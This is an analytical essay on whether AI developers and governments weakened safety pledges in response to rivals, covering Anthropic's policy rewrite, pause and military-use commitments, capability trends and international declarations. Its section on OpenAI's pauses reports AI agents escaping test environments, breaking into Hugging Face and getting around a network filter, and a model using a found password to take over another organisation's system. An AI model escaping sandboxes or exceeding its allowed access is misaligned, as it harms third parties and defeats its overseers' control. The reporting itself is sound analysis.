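The defence is even weaker for dangers that don't come from a determined attacker. If one company's chatbot sometimes encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves, a second company that loosens its safeguards puts its own users at risk too. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to accept lower safety standards by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

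### One defector or many small steps

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these clauses could weaken safety standards across the industry. In the first, one company's defection frees several others from their commitments at once. Suppose four companies have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a fifth releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 3. Each of the four could then claim that its own strictness no longer achieves much, and they could all drop towards 3 within weeks. If they had all made OpenAI's promise to stay above the competitor, they would have to stop somewhere above 3, but that could still be far below 8.

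The second way is gradual, and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Each company makes a change that adds only a little risk and looks acceptable on its own. If ten such decisions each raised the total risk by 5%, together they would raise it by about 63%. Nobody would have decided to accept that much, and the increase might go unnoticed unless a regulator or some other body was tracking the total.

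Both predictions are plausible, but Williams and colleagues give no example of a company using its clause, and either process could happen without anyone building faster.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No general promise, but delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
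| Current protections, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons | In use since May 2025 | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights from state hackers | Required once models became more capable | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Fixed levels, two steps ahead | For the whole industry, a recommendation to make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained |
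| A model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks | No longer a threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Removed |
| Reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
| Public safety goals | Not required | A "Roadmap" of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments |

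Anthropic also kept a senior employee in charge of the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply to what it calls highly capable models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

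Third, if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises don't cover the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, in which a close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic said this had not happened but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it said so again in July.

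Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In the assurance game, a two-in-three chance that the other side would hold back was enough for a player to do the same, while Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. It may rarely have that evidence, since companies can't easily check each other's safeguards.

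Anthropic has since strengthened some parts of the policy and weakened another. In April it clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the clarification and says that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no promise requires it. But that version no longer requires Anthropic to give the complete risk reports to every employee with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and its own growth.

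### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. Staff were under pressure to conclude that a model had not passed one of the higher thresholds, because concluding otherwise might have forced the company to stop training. He also thought Anthropic could not protect its model weights from the best state hackers in time without pausing, perhaps for years. More generally, he argued that AI changes too quickly for a company to know which binding promises it will later be glad to have made.

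Karnofsky also believed that some competitors close to the frontier, which he didn't name, would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gave *TIME* much the same reason for dropping the pledge. If Karnofsky is right, the pledge could not have restrained those companies, so they had no restraint to abandon when Anthropic dropped it.

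Many critics cared less about whether the change was wise than about how Anthropic had described the old promise. The opening summary in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. thezvi reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

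Anthropic's defenders answer that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the thresholds were clear, not that they would never change. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, because a company that corrects people for doubting its commitment can't reasonably expect them to have treated it as provisional.

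thezvi also notes a difference between the old competitor clause and the new policy. Under the old clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. It can now be the first to pass one without the safeguards it once required. He expects other companies to become less willing to bear costs for safety as a result.

Williams and Freund of GovAI say they reacted rather negatively at first, because without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy, partly because no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also thought it better for Anthropic to change the pledge openly than to leave in place a promise it would not have kept. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its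 own progress, and they would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

How much competitors learned from the exit depends on how they had read the old pledge. A competitor that took it as binding lost some assurance in February 2026 that Anthropic would stop, while one that had noticed the competitor clause would have known since October 2024 that Anthropic might not.

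### Four companies and their pause pledges

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and a questionnaire. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the published grades are averages.

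Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited conditions about competitors. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. These views could have influenced the grades more than the finding about pledges, which anyone can check against the published policies. The grades also cover much more than pledges. Anthropic kept the C+ it had received the previous December and still ranked first, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C.

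Anthropic's Chinese competitors DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no safety frameworks that they could weaken, so the index can't show whether Anthropic's rewrite changed what they were willing to promise. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, had joined the pledge made in Seoul to publish one by February 2025. Its failure to do so is closer to breaking a commitment than withdrawing from one, and it attracted far less attention than Anthropic's rewrite.

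By mid-2026 the leading companies were making a different kind of promise, which depended on their rivals acting too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to stop first or said what would trigger or end a pause.

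### Reversed bans on military use

According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the nine companies in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships too.

OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but still forbade using its models to develop weapons. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic announced a partnership to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. Google had promised in 2018, after protests by its employees, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025.

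The stated reasons suggest causes other than rivals' retreats, although this order would fit a chain in which each company's retreat encouraged the next. Google's executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead, but did not mention OpenAI's or Meta's new rules. Meta acted a few days after news that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of its models. The Pentagon was also a potential customer for all four companies, and it had money to spend regardless of which company changed its rules first.

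A company that saw a competitor win defence contracts may have found its own ban more expensive to keep. If it then dropped the ban, it would have been responding to lost business as much as to the competitor's dropped promise. To separate the two, we would need to know whether the company began reconsidering when the competitor changed its rules or only when the competitor started winning contracts.

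Competition does not loosen every promise. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

A company may find it hard to check whether even its remaining limits are being followed. The institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic over a reported link between its model and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

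### Did the exit cause the loosening?

Most of the loosening came before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause 16 months before that decision, and OpenAI added its own clause 10 months before it. Google DeepMind had added a condition and partly removed it by September 2025. The companies that had banned military use had also begun to reverse their bans. Dropping the pledge could have caused these changes only if the other companies had expected it more than a year ahead, and there is no sign that they did.

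Anthropic's earlier clause is a more plausible influence. It appeared a few months before Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's, and OpenAI's resembles it closely. Both apply when another developer has a dangerous model without similar safeguards, and both require the company to admit publicly what it is doing. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the first safety frameworks, had already recommended such an exception in 2023. Companies following the same advice under the same commercial pressure could have written similar clauses without copying one another.

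Anthropic's exit did not meet the conditions of OpenAI's clause either. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, not if a competitor only promises less for the future. Anthropic kept its existing protections when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The conditions could be met later if Anthropic releases a more capable model without the stronger security that its old policy would have required.

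The index isn't enough to establish what happened after the exit, because its evidence ends just over three months later and its finding about the four companies combines Anthropic's rewrite with changes made at other times. The institute says that five companies, including these four, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A company that rewrote its framework that spring may therefore have been preparing for a new law.

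The best evidence that Anthropic's exit led other companies to loosen their pledges would be a rival that kept its framework strict until 24 February 2026 and then dropped a specific promise, with internal documents from the time citing Anthropic's decision. Anthropic's exit would not be the cause if the rival had drafted the change before that date or made it only to comply with a new law.

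## Did AI companies speed up or slow down in response to each other?

If Anthropic's competitors sped up after it dropped its pause pledge on 24 February 2026, the best AI models should have started improving faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 150.0 in August 2025, 155.9 on 5 February 2026 and 167 on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose by about 12 points a year before Anthropic dropped the pledge and about 19 points a year afterwards.

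### Why the faster rise proves little

The comparison depends on only three scores, and Epoch revises its scores by up to a point. If the February score were one point higher, the two rates would be 14 and 18 points a year. If the August and September scores were also one point lower, both rates would be about 16 and the acceleration would disappear. All three errors are unlikely to occur together, but one or two of them would remove much of the difference.

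The choice of dates also matters. The index rose by about 16 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, and by 14 to 16 points a year over other periods. It rose more slowly than this trend in the six months before the exit, then caught up in the months after.

Some of the models released after Anthropic dropped its pledge already existed before then. Training a frontier model can take weeks or months, according to Anthropic's investor prospectus, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that the company held back Claude Mythos, one of its strongest models, from February to June. Anthropic must therefore have had Mythos in February, the month it dropped its pledge. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating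 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more than six months after Anthropic's exit, so it had time to change its plans. But OpenAI's gains in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had resumed with GPT-5.3, as thezvi points out, and OpenAI launched that model before the exit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

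Investment of that kind must have begun well before February. But Pachocki was explaining where the progress came from, so he would have had little reason to discuss a competitor's safety policy. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI, Google or xAI cited Anthropic's decision when setting a budget or a training date, and internal documents would be the best place to find out.

Industry-wide growth can also accelerate when no individual company's growth does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, May 2026) calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Todd attributes the acceleration mostly to Anthropic's growing share of the total, because Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's only 3- to 4-fold.

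The AI industry's combined revenue can grow faster each year even if no company changes its pace. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 1 and grows 10-fold every year, while another starts with 9 and grows 3-fold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. The extra revenue also pays for more computing, so AI companies had the money to speed up regardless of what any of them had promised.

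### How fast Anthropic itself was going

The most detailed measurement of any company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, studying internal test scores and computing records and holding about fifteen interviews.

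The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic using AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, everything else added about 20% to the old pace. Pressure from competitors would be part of that 20%, though it could also have pushed Anthropic to use AI more heavily.

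METR's finding is about Anthropic, the company that dropped the commitment, and is little evidence of how its rivals reacted. The faster period starts in October 2025, four months before Anthropic dropped the commitment. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to tests less than others do. The lower figure is not evidence that competitors sped up more than Anthropic.

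Companies may have responded in ways that are not yet visible in the public record. METR's estimate used models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate, made without the newest of these models, was 1.7 times. If competitors also keep their best models private for months, any acceleration will appear late in Epoch's public scores.

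Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Amodei has also conceded that being ahead "accelerates the field".

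Anthropic's leaders evidently think that competitors respond to the methods and models it develops. Those methods and models could speed competitors up even if Anthropic had kept its pledge, at least until the pledge required it to stop. Dropping the pledge might therefore matter later and less directly, if Anthropic builds a model that the old policy would have blocked and competitors hurry to match it.

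### When OpenAI held back

If competitors react to one another's restraint, they should also react when a company slows down. They had several opportunities to do so in the second half of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Holding back | Going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | |
| 3 September | | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei called for slower progress, and OpenAI's chief executive agreed | |
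| 22 September | | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI paused more training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Google released four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic disclosed a training delay to investors | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic gave details of its delay, and OpenAI proposed limits for the industry | |

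OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July, its AI agents escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

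In September another agent got around a network filter during training, and OpenAI paused work in which its most capable models use tools. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning that summer, after accidents of its own. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. Both companies had good reason to pause after such failures, whatever the other did.

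Anthropic did not stop its largest training runs when OpenAI cut back. One of its unreleased models finished training in August or September and another in September or October. Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both companies had probably started training these models before OpenAI's September pause. Neither company matched the pause, but this doesn't show that they sped up to take advantage of it.

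### Promises in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged companies on 12 September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and committed Anthropic to working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost immediately that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

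This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's promise leading another to make one, because Altman named Amodei and offered the same concession. Altman's general agreement with Amodei is weaker evidence of influence, because some people at OpenAI already held this view. Six days earlier, Pachocki had published an essay asking for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards.

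In his second essay, Amodei explains how he thinks such promises spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Even if Amodei is right, a company can win back recruits by copying a popular safety practice without slowing its model training.

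Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who can tell outsiders how fast a company is moving but don't slow it down. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and METR found that Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the old pace in October. Amodei had asked for slower progress rather than a halt, and the new model must have been nearly finished when he wrote. But competitors who wanted to match a slowdown at Anthropic would have seen little sign of one.

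### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic first disclosed an actual delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. It had postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect the weights from theft. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and gave better alignment as a second reason.

Anthropic made other sacrifices too. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also bars itself from using a newly trained frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones for the first 14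 days.

Amodei wants a law that would require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's last three unreleased models finished training roughly one to two months apart, so under such a law a new model might often have to wait until its successor was ready. The voluntary 14-day wait would be much less disruptive, especially since researchers can keep using older models in the meantime.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches says nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, but it still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. The training dates METR was given are consistent with that, but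 a natural gap in the schedule would not explain why Anthropic moved so many researchers to other work.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's announcement, so the release could not have been a response to the announcement. Google could have read about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus 23 days before the release. That is probably too little time to train and test a frontier model, and Google had started releasing the Gemini 4 series before Anthropic filed the prospectus. At most, Google could have responded by bringing the release forward by a few days or weeks.

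Anthropic might have been responding to OpenAI's slowdown. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, notes that OpenAI's safety problems had delayed it by about as much that autumn. He thinks Anthropic is also less worried about Chinese companies, which have found it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones. In the assurance game, a company that wants mutual restraint becomes more willing to hold back when it sees a rival doing so. It also risks less by delaying when its closest competitor has lost time.

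The timing fits this account, since Anthropic disclosed its delay a month after OpenAI's September pause. The prospectus also gives some indirect support. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too. A company with that policy would presumably consider its competitors' schedules when setting its own. But Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons and didn't credit OpenAI, so the account is still a guess.

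### OpenAI's answer on 30 November

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future*. They proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Before moving to each new level, a company would have to show that it had protected against that level's risks, starting by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing. They wanted the whole industry to agree on the rules, because otherwise a careful company would lose to a careless one.

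OpenAI had worked out much of its policy before Amodei's essay appeared. On 22 November, Pachocki had proposed common limits, using perplexity (how well a model predicts text) as one of the measures. OpenAI may still have chosen to publish on 30 November because Anthropic published that day.

Anthropic postponed a training run on its own, while OpenAI proposed limits that would take effect once others agreed to them. In its statement, OpenAI didn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News. Pachocki's proposal also left open exactly what safety milestone companies would have to reach before crossing a limit, and who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

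A common limit could also restrain one company more than another by accident. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.91, and another predicts the same text equally well but uses 30% more tokens. The second model's log-perplexity would be 0.91 ÷ 1.3 = 0.70, which is within the range where Pachocki expects major new capabilities. Anthropic would have to stop much earlier than OpenAI unless the rule corrected for this.

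OpenAI would match Anthropic's action by postponing a major training run of its own. By early December it was too soon to judge whether any competitor would do this, and a company might not announce such a decision. The Epoch index would not help much in detecting a delay either. At 16 points a year, a six-week delay would set a company back by just under 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from a re-estimate of up to a point in each score. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have set it back by about 0.6 points even if the pause had stopped all progress.

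### Shared reasons to slow down

The summer's accidents gave both Anthropic and OpenAI direct reasons to be more careful. They also created political risk for companies that had not caused them. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic would therefore have had a reason to look careful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had never paused anything.

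In late November, calls for new restrictions were still growing in Washington, where the balance of power was about to change. The White House accord signed in September had recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. A company that expects a law to slow everyone down gives up less by slowing down early, and it may gain some influence over what the law requires. Each company could have reasoned this way without considering what its competitors were doing.

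Anthropic's stock-market listing is harder to interpret. The company raised about $81 billion and began trading on 19 November. It had told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", so it had a financial reason not to slow down. But it also had a reason to convince new shareholders that it would avoid an expensive accident.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his second essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The increase doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because they could have read about it in the prospectus five weeks earlier. The index company MSCI also added the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

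Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos from February to June came before the summer's accidents and the listing, so neither can explain it. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. If so, its competitors used the time to catch up. But a competitor can only match a delay it knows about, and Amodei gave this estimate in October, after the delay had ended.

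## What governments did after dropping AI commitments

In January 2025 the United States revoked a federal order that made AI developers report their largest training runs. It later declined to sign two international declarations on AI. Only the revocation dropped an existing commitment, since a government that declines to sign a new text isn't withdrawing anything others were relying on.

| Date | Text | What it asked for | What happened |
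|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the US government on very large training runs | The United States revoked it |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit declaration | Open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI | About 60 countries signed, including China. The United States and Britain declined |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons | 35 of 85 countries signed. The United States and China declined |

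### The order on large training runs

The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, along with how they protected the model's weights and how the model did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. The order did not forbid any training run, so it limited AI only in a loose sense.

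President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House said the order had burdened developers with unnecessary government control. Three days later, Trump signed a new order that made American "global AI dominance" the goal. Foreign governments had months of warning, because the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform. A rival could have started to respond then, or after the election that November.

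They also had little to respond to, because developers sent their reports to the US Commerce Department, which did not publish them. China could not see what American companies were training while the order was in force, so it lost no information when the order ended.

### What China did next

China spent heavily on AI in 2025, but most of the spending continued earlier plans. A state-backed AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan was registered on 17 January, three days before the revocation. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government had announced AI Plus in March 2024, and a 2017 national plan already aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The official defence budget grew by 7.2% in 2025, the same rate as in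 each of the two previous years.

The plans could still have grown because of the revocation, but the AI Plus document doesn't mention it. That omission is stronger evidence against a link than it would usually be, because China often says so when it is responding to an American measure. When the United States tightened its chip export controls on 2 December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures within days, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

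Chip controls also explain the direction of Chinese policy better than the revoked order does. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China had to become self-reliant in AI, including its chips and basic software. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The reporting rule in the revoked American order made no difference to Xi's goal or Liang's problem.

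DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that Trump revoked the order, so R1 could not have been a response. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model whose details it had published in December. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the order's threshold, so the order would not have covered V3's training even if DeepSeek had been an American company.

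DeepSeek's release of R1 makes it very hard to tell what effect the revocation had in the months that followed. After R1's release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January. Trump had also just announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. R1 and Stargate both gave governments and companies a much bigger reason to raise their AI budgets that spring than the end of a reporting rule did.

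Meanwhile, China tightened some of its domestic rules. In March 2025 it ordered online services to label AI-generated content starting that September. Labels don't slow down training, but the rule is evidence that Beijing didn't take the revocation as a cue to deregulate.

### What the European Union did next

The European Union kept its own version of the rule the United States had dropped. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must also assess and reduce the most serious risks from these models.

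The Commission did retreat elsewhere. In February 2025 it said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. American pressure may have contributed, since Vice-President JD Vance had attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris. But Mario Draghi had already criticized the burden of digital rules in a September 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness, which the Commission had requested.

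Europe's new spending was more clearly a response to American investment. Just before the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI and called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the American AI infrastructure project. On 11 February, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion. Macron would have had the same reason to respond to American investment if Biden's order had still been in force.

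### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the text wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. At least one of the two refusals, then, was not a sign that the country wanted to race.

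Signing the declaration also revealed little about what a government would do next. China signed, and six months later it published a plan to spread AI through its whole economy. The plan did not break the declaration, which set no limit on training, spending or military use.

A rival can learn little from such a refusal, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the rival thinks another government is equally likely to favour restraint or racing, and that 70% of governments that favour restraint would sign a vague declaration. Suppose 60% of those that favour racing would sign it too, since it wouldn't restrict them. After a refusal, the rival should put the chance that the government favours restraint at 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%, down from 50%. If the declaration had required inspections, far fewer governments that favour racing would have signed, so both a signature and a refusal would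 have been more informative.

The refusals did not last either. In February 2026, the United States and Britain endorsed the declaration of the next AI summit, in New Delhi.

### A Coruña

The meeting in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026 was the third in a separate series on military AI. The 35 signatories, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and some sharing of information about national oversight.

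The American refusal in A Coruña was closer to a withdrawal than the one in Paris, because the United States had endorsed the texts of both earlier meetings, in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. China had endorsed only the Hague text. Neither government seems to have published a detailed reason for declining in A Coruña. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign. The Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

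Ten months later, no government is known to have ordered a weapon or raised a budget because of these refusals. The big programmes began before them. China already expected "intelligent warfare" in its 2019 defence white paper, and the US defence secretary ordered his forces to adopt AI much faster in January 2026, a month before the United States refused to sign at the meeting. European signatories were rearming because of Russia.

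### Human control of weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement was a short political statement with no definitions or inspections.

Neither side appears to have renounced the Lima statement, and in December 2024 Congress passed a law that makes human action in nuclear decisions a matter of American policy. But Trump did not make the statement, and the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi on 19 November 2026 does not repeat it. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", but he did not mention weapons.

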